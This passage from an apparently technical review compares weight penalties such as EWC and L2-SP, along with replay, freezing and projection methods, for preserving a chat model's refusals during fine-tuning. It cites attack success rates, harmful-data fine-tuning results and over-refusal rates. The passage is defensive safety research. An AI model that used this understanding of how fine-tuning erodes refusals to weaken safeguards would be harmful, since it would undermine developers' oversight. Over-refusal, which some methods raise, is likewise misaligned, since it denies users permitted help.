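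A poor Fisher estimate probably doesn't explain the near tie, because the experiment averaged over every possible class, as the exact estimator does. Adam can't be responsible either, since the experiment used ordinary gradient descent with momentum. The researchers had expected the Fisher version to win. They explain that the goal was to do well on the new task, and sensitivity on the old task may be of little use for that. Penalty strengths chosen to preserve the old task might have produced a larger gap.

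### Fact-checking with BERT and RoBERTa

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) found a larger benefit from Fisher weighting in text classifiers. The classifiers had learned to judge whether Wikipedia evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient (the FEVER task). They often guessed the answer from the claim alone, so Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned them on about 700 examples in which this shortcut fails.

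The new examples had only two of the three labels, and the models lost accuracy on the original task. Fine-tuning a chat model on data without refusals is similar, because one kind of answer is also missing from the training data. BERT is an early pretrained language model similar to RoBERTa, and ESIM is an older recurrent network, used here with two kinds of word representation. Each result is an average over five training runs.

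| Model | Old task before fine-tuning | Old task after: no penalty | Equal penalty | EWC | New task after: no penalty | Equal penalty | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.1% | 82.5% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| ESIM with GloVe | 79.9% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 80.2% | 76.5% | 73.7% | 78.1% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 69.2% |

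EWC prevented 42% of BERT's loss on the old task and 47% of RoBERTa's, compared with 13% and 11% for the equal penalty. But both models scored about 1.5 points lower on the new task with EWC, and a stronger equal penalty might have given a similar result. ESIM with GloVe is better evidence for Fisher weighting, because new-task accuracy was almost the same and EWC preserved 1.4 points more accuracy on the old task. The ELMo result is hard to interpret because the model forgot more with the equal penalty than with no penalty. A pull toward the starting weights shouldn't cause that by itself, so the runs may have differed in learning rate or length.

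The choice of strength probably worked against the equal penalty. Thorne and Vlachos selected settings by accuracy on the new data, which favors a weak penalty. Their published search covers strengths from 10⁶ to 10⁸, and they chose 10⁷ for EWC. With every Fisher value set to 1, a strength of 10⁷ would hold nearly every weight in place, yet the equal-penalty models learned the new task well, so their strength must have been much lower. The paper does not report it. Thorne and Vlachos also compared EWC with plain fine-tuning across a range of settings and found that EWC gave the better trade-off, but they did not plot this trade-off for the equal penalty.

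### Many tasks in sequence

The largest gains come from small networks that learn several tasks from scratch. Li, Dangel and colleagues, who proposed reusing Adam's record as a Fisher estimate, compared ordinary EWC with a baseline that uses no Fisher values. They tested networks with between 0.4 and 2.1 million weights on Split MNIST with five tasks, shuffled MNIST with ten, and CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes.

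| Test | Task known: EWC | Task known: baseline | Task unknown, shared outputs: EWC | Task unknown, shared outputs: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.6% | 95.9% | 65.8% | 56.6% |
| Shuffled MNIST | 94.6% | 78.2% | 94.6% | 80.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 61.8% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

EWC beat the baseline by 4 to 16 points when the network knew which task an image belonged to, and by 3 to 14 points when the tasks shared outputs. A chat model is closer to the second case, because it uses one vocabulary for everything and has to infer from the prompt whether to help or refuse. In a harder case, where the network had to choose among the classes of all the tasks, EWC made almost no difference on Split MNIST or CIFAR-100.

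These numbers probably don't compare Fisher weighting with equal weighting. The paper first describes the baseline as training "without regularization" and later as EWC with the identity matrix in place of the Fisher, which would be an equal penalty. The baseline was probably plain training, because its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.8%, almost the same as the 61.5% that Li, Dangel and colleagues got when they used Adam's record without rescaling it, which makes the penalty far too weak. If so, the gains include the benefit of having an anchor at all. Even if the baseline did use an equal penalty, its strength may have been poorly tuned, since the paper doesn't describe a separate search for it.

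In the original EWC experiments, an equal penalty left too little room for new learning. This result supports Fisher weighting more directly than the table above does, but it also comes from a small network trained from scratch.

### Why the results differ

The number of tasks is one likely reason. If a network keeps a separate penalty for each earlier task, then after nine tasks equal penalties pull on every weight nine times as hard as after one, including weights that none of the tasks need. EWC leaves those weights almost free to change, so its advantage should grow as tasks accumulate. Li and colleagues trained on only one new task, so an equal penalty had little chance to interfere with learning.

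The network's starting point also affects the comparison. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has features useful for recognizing dogs, so its weights don't have to move far, while a network trained from scratch on a few digits has to change much more for the next task. For small moves, damage to the old task grows with the square of the distance. If every weight moves a tenth as far, the damage is a hundred times smaller under either penalty, and even a large relative difference between them can be hard to detect.

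Differences in tuning could also explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation and found little difference between the equal and Fisher-weighted penalties. The comparisons that found larger gaps either don't report the strength of the equal penalty or may not have used an equal penalty at all.

Like Li and colleagues' networks, an aligned chat model starts from pretrained weights and often has a single new task, but its developer cares mainly about the old behavior. Most plausibly, the anchor provides most of the protection in the first round of fine-tuning, and Fisher weighting adds a little at first and more over several rounds. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers, and the poor Fisher values of confident refusals could reduce or reverse the benefit of Fisher weighting.

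### Which distance predicts forgetting

If Fisher weighting identifies the important weights, Fisher-weighted distance from the starting point should predict forgetting better than unweighted distance. *RL's Razor* tested several such measures on a network with about half a million weights. The researchers first trained it jointly on recognizing clothes and classifying handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes.

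They did this with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at many learning rates, which gave about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints for each method. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to the loss of accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the original model's answers | 0.96 |
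| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers | 0.93 |
| Fisher-weighted squared distance between the weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Squared distance between internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted distance predicts forgetting much better than the L1 distance, but this is not a fair test of the weighting, because only the Fisher-weighted distance squares the changes. The researchers did not test the plain squared distance that L2-SP penalizes. The spectral norm, the most that a weight change can stretch any input, uses no information about the old task and still predicts forgetting as well as the Fisher-weighted distance. The choice of norm alone can therefore account for a gap as large as the one between 0.34 and 0.58.

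These results also don't show how well either distance works as a penalty. The runs had no weight penalty, and the highest learning rate was over 300 times the lowest, so some networks probably moved well outside the region where the Fisher approximation is accurate. A penalty would have kept them closer to their starting weights.

The evidence for KL divergence includes an experiment as well as correlations. For each digit image, the researchers worked out the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on labels drawn from these distributions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so choosing answers closer to the original model reduced forgetting. The experiment changed the training data rather than adding a penalty. The R² for KL divergence fell to 0.71 in a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, fine-tuned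 on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The comparison with weight distances covers only the small network.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three tasks: following instructions, answering MMLU questions and solving arithmetic puzzles. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning, supervised training on a larger model's answers, and supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with the average drop in performance on other tests, including two safety tests.

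The correlation is weak partly because it compares divergences across tasks. Llama lost nothing on the other tests after reinforcement learning on the puzzles, despite a divergence of 70.6, but lost 34.6 points after supervised training on its own MMLU answers, with a divergence of only 39.3. Taking the logarithm of the divergence shrinks these differences in scale but raises the correlation only to 0.62.

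The relationship is also unreliable within a task. Reinforcement learning always had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of six cases. KL divergence on the new task apparently reflects large differences between training methods, but it may not reflect one as small as that between L2-SP and EWC in Li and colleagues' experiments.

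### Language models, and the missing experiment

No published study seems to have tuned L2-SP and EWC separately from the same aligned chat model and compared the results. The closest comparison in a recent language model is in *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a model that finds relevant instructions for AI agents in a library of 34,396 "skills". They trained it on mostly synthetic data and tested whether it could still find skills for real tasks, measured by the share of correct skills among its top ten results.

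| Training | Synthetic tasks (2,414) | First real set (21 tasks) | Second real set (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.850 |
| LoRA without a penalty, rank 16 | 0.577 | 0.507 | 0.650 |
| LoRA with an equal penalty, rank 8 | 0.608 | 0.540 | 0.850 |
| LoRA with EWC, rank 8 | 0.607 | 0.540 | 0.850 |

The two penalties tie, but both may have had very little effect. Compared with the run without a penalty, the runs with one also used a quarter of the learning rate, half the LoRA rank and fewer weight matrices. Two other methods, which anchor the model's outputs, gave nearly identical scores under the same gentler settings. Murtaza and colleagues varied the strength of one of those methods and found that it mattered much less than the LoRA rank. Their formulas for both weight penalties also divide by the number of trainable weights, over a million here, so the pull on each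 weight was probably tiny unless the penalty strength was very large. A run with the gentler settings and no penalty would show whether either penalty had any effect.

*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) trained language models on English and then on German or Finnish, and EWC also had little effect there. It reduced the Fisher-weighted distance from the English model by only about 6% and changed the similarity of the transformer layers' representations to the English model's by less than 0.001. Reporting this distance is useful because it shows when a penalty has barely restrained the weights it was meant to protect.

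Comparisons in language models also tend to tune some methods more than others. In *From Weights to Features*, the researchers tuned the strength of only one baseline, EWC. On Gemma, they tried 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and chose 100. At 10,000, the model kept almost everything it had learned but learned little new. They reused 100 for two other methods, after rescaling those methods' importance scores to have the same average as EWC's Fisher values.

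Matching the penalties' average strength, though convenient, doesn't make them equally restrictive. In the two-weight example, L2-SP needs α = 5.05 to match EWC's average pull, but it reaches the same new-task loss as EWC at α = 1.825. At α = 5.05, L2-SP would look worse at learning only because its penalty was too strong, so the strength of each penalty needs to be tuned separately.

*Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) has a suitable design for a two-task comparison. Both penalties pull toward the same first-task weights, ordinary weight decay is off, and each penalty has its own range of strengths, 0.01 to 1 for the equal penalty and 0.01 to 10 for EWC. These ranges may still be too narrow, because if the Fisher values average 0.001, the strongest EWC setting pulls on an average weight only as hard as the weakest equal penalty.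 A comparison on an aligned chat model could use the same design with wider ranges.

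## What the penalties do for refusals

Few experiments measure refusals under either penalty. Two of them include EWC, and a third includes what is probably L2-SP. In all three, the penalty is one of several methods compared, and nobody seems to have measured how refusals change as the penalty gets stronger.

### EWC on a model trained to refuse

Alssum and colleagues aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B with 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the aligned model with LoRA for three epochs on one new task at a time: 5,000 grade-school math problems, 5,000 film-review sentences or 10,000 Python exercises. None of this data was harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) below is an average over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, as the judge.

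| Method | Math: ASR | Math: solved | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: ASR | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Matching hidden states (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
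| Replay with stored logits (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC lowered the ASR on every task. On math it barely interfered with learning, but it prevented only a third of the harmful answers. It prevented four fifths on code, but the model solved only about 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning.

A single λ that was too weak for math and too strong for code would produce this pattern, since a fixed λ protects the old behavior less when the new loss has larger gradients. Alssum and colleagues kept their training settings the same across tasks, but they report neither λ nor how they estimated the Fisher values. A stronger penalty might have preserved more refusals on math, where EWC had barely reduced task performance. The code result is harder to excuse, because the other three methods in the table reached a lower ASR while solving more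 than twice as many problems.

The Fisher estimate could also be at fault. The model had just trained on 5,000 refusals, so it was probably confident in them, and confident refusals tend to produce low Fisher values. It is unclear whether the penalty applied to the LoRA factors or the merged weights.

### Other uses of the same safety examples

Dark experience replay (DER) stores a few safety examples along with the aligned model's logits for them. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the squared difference between the current logits and the stored ones. EWC approximates this kind of output penalty by penalizing changes to the weights. With stored examples equal to 5% of the new data, DER kept the ASR at or below 0.7% and lowered scores on the new tasks by one to three points.

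A-GEM also stores safety examples. It compares the gradient of the new loss with the gradient on those examples, and if the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part before updating the weights. A-GEM worked about as well as DER on harmless data.

EWC also needs examples of refusals to estimate its Fisher values. Anyone who can run EWC can therefore usually run DER, which doesn't need a Fisher value for every weight. The main exception is a user who receives published Fisher values without the data behind them. DER also needs little data. When 10% of the math data was harmful, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

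Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is closer to L2-SP, because it needs only the aligned checkpoint. Alssum and colleagues' version runs each new-task prompt through both the current and the aligned model and penalizes the squared distance between their last hidden states. Its ASR was at most 4.3%. The prompts were math problems, review sentences and programming exercises, so preserving how the model processes ordinary text was apparently enough to preserve most refusals. This is encouraging for L2-SP, which also uses no safety data, although L2-SP constrains weights rather than hidden states.

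### Harmful training data and over-refusal

Alssum and colleagues dropped EWC after this first comparison. They didn't test it on data that contained harmful answers or measure how often models trained with it refused harmless requests.

Their results for the other methods suggest that EWC and L2-SP could also fail once the share of harmful data is high enough. With harmful examples making up 20% of the math data, LwF's ASR was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. Like EWC and L2-SP, LwF resists change with a fixed strength, while the pressure to change grows with the share of harmful data. DER is in a better position because it keeps training the model on how to respond to harmful requests.

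It is hard to tell how suddenly LwF failed because one set of its reported figures may be a copying error. Its ASR is 2.7% on math, 2.1% on sentiment and 4.3% on code both with harmless data and with 10% harmful data, and three exact matches are unlikely.

The over-refusal test used XSTest and two versions of OR-Bench, after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful:

| Method | Harmless requests refused, math | Sentiment | Code |
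|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model refused almost no requests, harmful or harmless. DER and Lisa, a method described below, both keep training on safety data, and DER's stored examples are all harmful requests with refusals. This probably taught the model to refuse too broadly. The table doesn't include the aligned model's refusal rate, so it's unclear whether LwF preserved the original balance or made the model less cautious.

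Kim and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. A-GEM cut the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the model's score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, many of which look suspicious, fell from 80.5 to 67.6.

Weight penalties might cause less over-refusal than replay. As the penalty gets stronger, the model approaches the aligned checkpoint, so its over-refusal rate approaches the checkpoint's rate. Replay keeps rewarding refusals, so it doesn't limit refusals of harmless requests in this way. At moderate strength, however, EWC could still increase over-refusal if its Fisher values were computed only from refusals.

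### Lisa's moving anchor

Lisa, which Huang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, alternates between training on safety examples and training on the user's data. In each phase it adds a proximal term, (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_switch‖², where θ_switch is the model's weights at the last switch between phases. The term has the same form as L2-SP and penalizes changes to every weight equally, but its anchor changes at each switch.

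Several later papers retest Lisa as a baseline for their own methods, including *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026). The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models fine-tuned on grade-school math.

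| Retest | Harmful share of the data | Harmful answers: plain | Harmful answers: Lisa | Math accuracy: plain | Math accuracy: Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | 10% | 76.7% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 56.0% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 19.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | 0% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Kim, Won and colleagues | 0% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 41.2% | 14.4% |

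Lisa reduced harmful answers in all four tests, but it lowered math accuracy by 2 to 37 points. The benefit also depends on the model. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Kim, Won and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3.6% without Lisa and 4.2% with it.

These results give little evidence about the effect of the proximal term itself. Lisa's safety phases would restore some refusals even without it, and none of the retests separates the two effects.

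### An equal penalty, and averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also tested an "l₂ regularization" on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They don't give its formula or strength, but they cite a method that pulls weights toward their initial values, so the penalty was probably L2-SP. Utility in the table is the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation and instruction following on a ten-point scale.

| Method | Dolly: ASR | Dolly: utility | Alpaca: ASR | Alpaca: utility |
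|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| l₂ regularization | 14.42% | 3.81 | 18.46% | 4.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning, better settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Replay of safety examples | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| Moving average of the weights | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

The L2-SP penalty barely improved refusals, adding 8 of the 520 requests on Dolly and none on Alpaca, and utility fell on both datasets. This is strange because the original chat model already refuses harmful requests and follows instructions well. A strong pull toward that model should have improved both refusals and utility, and a weak pull should have changed little. The penalty's strength may have been poorly chosen, or its anchor may not have been the original chat model, so this is weak evidence against L2-SP in general.

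The gentler training settings, including larger batches and more gradient accumulation, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) far more. They also cut ASR from 63.5% to 13.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a Phi-3 model. They were less effective against WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where Llama-2's ASR fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

The last row of the table is Kim and colleagues' own method. They describe it as a way to retain the original model's safety by keeping a moving average of the weights:

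$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

The average starts at θ⁰, but after t steps the original weights make up only mᵗ of it. At m = 0.25, the value used for the 2.70% result, they make up 0.1% after five steps. The formula therefore averages the last few steps of training and does not keep pulling the weights toward the aligned checkpoint. If the program instead continued training from the averaged weights, each step would be 25% shorter. Neither version explains such a large fall in ASR.

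Mixing in θ⁰ itself after every step would explain it. This would apply L2-SP outside the optimizer and undo a quarter of the weights' distance from the aligned model each time, so they could never get more than about three steps away. Kim and colleagues' code may do something like this, but the published formula doesn't.

They also tried a simpler anchor, merging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones after training. Averaging the two sets equally seems to have brought the attack success rate below 3% with little change in utility. This average halves the weights' movement from the original in every direction, which cuts the damage to a quarter when the movement is small. L2-SP instead shrinks movement most in directions where the new loss is flat, so it should keep more of the new learning for the same average pull toward the original weights. Merging takes no extra training, so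 it is an obvious baseline for both penalties.

### Fisher information in other safety methods

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested EWC on chat models fine-tuned with LoRA on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, with 5,000 examples in each round. Its safety score averages the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts, truthfulness on TruthfulQA and freedom from bias on the BBQ test.

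| Method | Llama-2-7B: safety | Llama-2-7B: new tasks | Mistral-7B: safety | Mistral-7B: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| 10% safety data in each round | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

EWC prevented 18% of the safety loss on Llama-2 and 19% on Mistral, and both models learned 87% as much as with plain LoRA. Mixing in safety data prevented more of the loss and let the models learn more. The scores may be unreliable, because a starting average of 91.4 is possible only if Llama-2 scored at least 74% on TruthfulQA. Kim and colleagues, using their own judge, measured between 33% and 49% for fine-tuned versions of the same model.

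The moving anchor discussed earlier could have weakened EWC here. Guo, Wu and Yiu recomputed the Fisher values for each round. If they also re-centered the penalty, by the code round it was pulling the weights toward those of a model that had already lost some safety. Under plain LoRA, the safety score dropped by 13.1 points in the first round, 16.8 in the second and 17.9 in the third.

Like EWC, SafeAnchor uses Fisher information. It computes an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer's LoRA weights from 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers, including the interactions between weights that EWC's diagonal drops. About eight eigenvectors per layer account for 90% of the matrix. SafeAnchor then removes the part of each new-task gradient that lies along those eigenvectors. This step alone gave a safety score of 79.6 and a new-task score of 58.3, compared with 52.1 and 59.4 for EWC.

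So Fisher information can identify directions that matter for safety, but the diagonal penalty seems to use it poorly. A higher λ might have narrowed the gap, though EWC scored only one point above the projection on the new task, which left little room to raise λ.

The complete SafeAnchor method relaxes the projection in less sensitive layers. It also adds a KL penalty on safety prompts and 200 steps of safety training whenever refusals fall too far. The KL penalty contributed only 1.3 points, presumably because the projection had already prevented most of the loss.

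In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) used a Fisher-weighted penalty, which is closer to EWC. They split the LoRA update into two parts. The Fisher-weighted penalty restrains the part that lies along the top eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix. The other part is for the new task and has its own penalty, and a further term discourages overlap between the two. On a Llama 3 model, they report up to 50% less loss of alignment than with ordinary fine-tuning.

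However, Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix through gradients of the new task's loss, so its top eigenvectors are the directions that matter most to the new task. Penalizing movement along them protects refusals only if refusals depend on the same directions. They say that movement along these eigenvectors did reduce refusals, but a Fisher matrix computed on refusals would be the more natural choice.

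The benefit of the Fisher penalty alone is also unclear. The refusal comparison tests the complete method against plain LoRA and full fine-tuning, while the main ablation, which adds one component at a time, measures accuracy on the new tasks rather than refusals. The harmless half of the 10,000 test prompts comes largely from MMLU, whose questions rarely look dangerous, so it is a weak test of over-refusal.

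### A small penalty can hide a large loss

Both penalties measure how far the weights have moved, but refusals can disappear after a very small move. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights refuses a request with probability 0.998 (log-odds of 6), and the gradient of the log-odds has length 10, spread evenly over all the weights. Moving the weights 0.6 against the gradient lowers the log-odds to 0 and the probability of refusal to 0.5. Each weight changes by only 0.000007, less than one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001.

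| Measure of the change | Value |
|---|---|
| True KL divergence on this request | 0.68 |
| Quadratic formula with the full Fisher matrix | 0.044 |
| L2-SP penalty, α = 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| EWC penalty with the diagonal Fisher, λ = 1 | 0.000000000006 |

As in the earlier one-weight example, the quadratic formula underestimates the damage to a confident refusal. Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix lowers the estimate by another factor of 7 billion, because all the weights move together. Every weight has the same Fisher value in this example, so EWC is L2-SP with a different strength. Either penalty can prevent the move if it is strong enough, but it then restrains every other move of the same length just as much.

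This is an extreme case. Real gradients differ between prompts and concentrate on some weights more than others, so EWC can penalize changes to those weights more heavily. There is also no reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning data to push the weights straight along this gradient, though Springer and colleagues showed that the loss surface's curvature can turn training toward sensitive directions. Still, a low penalty value is no evidence that a model's refusals are intact, so the developer has to test them.

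Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the direction of a weight change matters in real models. They defined the alignment direction as the difference between a model's aligned and base weights. They then moved the aligned model's weights along that direction, and separately along the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data, until the model stopped being safe.

| Model | Tolerated move, alignment direction | Tolerated move, harmful direction | Ratio |
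|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

L2-SP penalizes a move of a given length equally in either direction. A Fisher penalty could in principle penalize the two differently. If damage grows as ½Fd², the harmful direction in Llama-2 should have about 13² = 169 times the Fisher value of the alignment direction. But if both directions change the same weights by similar amounts, EWC's diagonal approximation gives them nearly the same penalty, as it did for (1, −1) and (1, 1) in the earlier example.

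Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the safe region as a basin with a sharp edge. That edge would be a problem even for a penalty that used the full Fisher matrix, because the matrix describes the loss only at the starting point. A basin with a flat floor and a steep wall has almost no curvature at its center, so the penalty would still be low when the model reached the wall.

Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights changed more tended to have a higher attack success rate. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to every weight of Llama-2-7B-Chat, its refusals disappeared while its utility declined slowly. Limiting how far the weights move in total should therefore help preserve refusals, but the safe limit depends on the direction in which the new data moves them.

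### AsFT may be L2-SP in disguise

To keep a model inside the basin, Yang, Zhang and colleagues penalize movement at right angles to the alignment direction. If ΔW is the weight change and C⊥ removes its component along the alignment direction, their method, AsFT, minimizes

$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\lVert C^{\perp}\Delta W\rVert^2$$

They justify this partly by showing that updates from harmful data are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. But in a space with so many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, and their own random directions had an average similarity of only 0.008.

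If C⊥ removes one direction per weight matrix, a cosine of 0.0006 also means that AsFT penalizes almost the entire update, exempting less than a millionth of its squared length. AsFT is then practically L2-SP with α = 2λ. The formula may instead exempt a larger subspace, which would weaken the resemblance. A test in the AsFT paper fits the first reading. Penalizing only movement along the alignment direction did not improve safety, as one would expect if that penalty restrained almost none of the update.

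On this reading, AsFT is the best available evidence that an equal pull can protect refusals. Averaged over four new tasks with 10% harmful data, it cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 35.5% to 6.9%, while task performance rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 all worked reasonably well.

Later tests showed larger losses in accuracy. In Kim, Won and colleagues' experiment on math, AsFT reduced the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.8% to 5.3%, but accuracy fell from 41.2% to 19.7%. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 36.6% and the ASR hardly changed. In Peng and colleagues' math experiment, harmful answers from Llama-2 fell from 52.2% to 20.3%, and accuracy fell from 70.8% to 57.4%. A uniform penalty could well have this effect, since it both protects refusals and blocks learning whenever the new task needs large changes. Differences in learning rate and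 penalty strength could also explain much of the disagreement.

### Freezing the important weights

EWC assumes that protecting the most important weights protects the behavior. Freezing those weights is a more drastic version of EWC, equivalent to setting their Fisher values to infinity and the rest to zero. Wei, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They froze small regions of the network that they had identified as critical for safety, but fine-tuning could still remove the model's refusals.

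Kim, Won and colleagues tested how much freezing helps. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model on a new task, then measured the attack success rate for direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals).

| Weights frozen | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10% most relevant to safety | 34.0% |
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 18.4% |
| 10%, in rotated coordinates | 14.7% |

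Freezing the top 10% of weights prevented just over a third of the harmful answers, and even with half of the weights frozen, 18.4% of the attacks succeeded. Safety evidently also depends on many weights outside the top group. This is a serious problem for EWC if its Fisher values are concentrated in a small share of the weights, because the rest can move almost freely. L2-SP pulls every weight toward its starting value, though this also restricts many weights that don't matter. The small constant suggested earlier for weights with zero Fisher values would give EWC some of the same protection.

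In the last row, Kim, Won and colleagues changed the coordinates before freezing anything. They ran harmful prompts and refusals through the model, collected the inputs to each weight matrix, and used the main directions of those inputs as new axes. EK-FAC would use the same input-side axes for this data. Freezing 10% of the weights in the new coordinates worked better than freezing half of the original weights. An EWC penalty with one Fisher value per rotated coordinate might therefore protect refusals better than the usual diagonal, though nobody seems to have tried it on an aligned model.

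Rotation had a smaller advantage when the starting model was Llama-2-7B-Chat. Full fine-tuning on math gave an ASR of 20.8%. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates cut it to 9.2%, with a math accuracy of 40.4%, and freezing them in the rotated coordinates cut it to 6.9%, with a math accuracy of 39.0%. Freezing therefore gave most of the benefit without rotation. In the rotated coordinates, freezing 1% of the weights worked as well as freezing 10%, with an ASR of 6.8%. Freezing may not be the only cause of the improvement, because Adam behaves differently in rotated coordinates. A run in those coordinates with nothing frozen would help settle this.

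In the same experiments, SN-Tune, which freezes whole neurons, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with no protection. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing neurons is unlikely to cause such damage by itself. The difference may come from the learning rates, which Kim, Won and colleagues chose separately for each method.

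### Are limits on the weights enough?

Peng and colleagues argue that no limit on the weights alone can guarantee safety. Consider one layer with weights W, inputs h and outputs f(Wh). For small changes, its outputs change by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The second term inside the parentheses comes from changes to the layer's own weights, and the first from changes to its inputs. Even if ΔW is zero, the outputs change when Δh is not. Peng and colleagues conclude that a method must also limit changes to the activations, the values that pass between layers.

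The objection is correct for a single layer but weaker for a whole network. For a given prompt, a layer's inputs can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so a penalty that kept every weight fixed would also keep every activation fixed. The objection therefore applies mainly to methods that protect only some of the weights. L2-SP applied to all the weights also limits changes to the activations, although it doesn't measure them.

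Small changes can still build up. If each of 32 layers alters its output by 1% and the changes compound, the total is 37%. L2-SP doesn't account for this. EWC partly does, because the gradient for an early weight includes its effect on all later layers. But its diagonal approximation leaves out interactions between layers, so it doesn't capture the extra damage when several layers change together.

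Peng and colleagues' method, CWAC, projects weight updates so that a layer's outputs on harmful prompts barely change, and it penalizes changes in internal features associated with refusals. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the average rate of harmful answers across three tasks from 52.5% to 10.8%. The projection alone beat most of the competing methods across four models, but combining it with the penalty always worked better.

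This supports adding an activation penalty, but it doesn't test L2-SP or EWC, or show that limits on the weights fail. The projection controls the direction of each update, so a harmful update gets through only if it leaves the outputs on known harmful prompts unchanged. A distance penalty allows some movement in every direction, including those that weaken refusals.

### When narrow training causes broad harm

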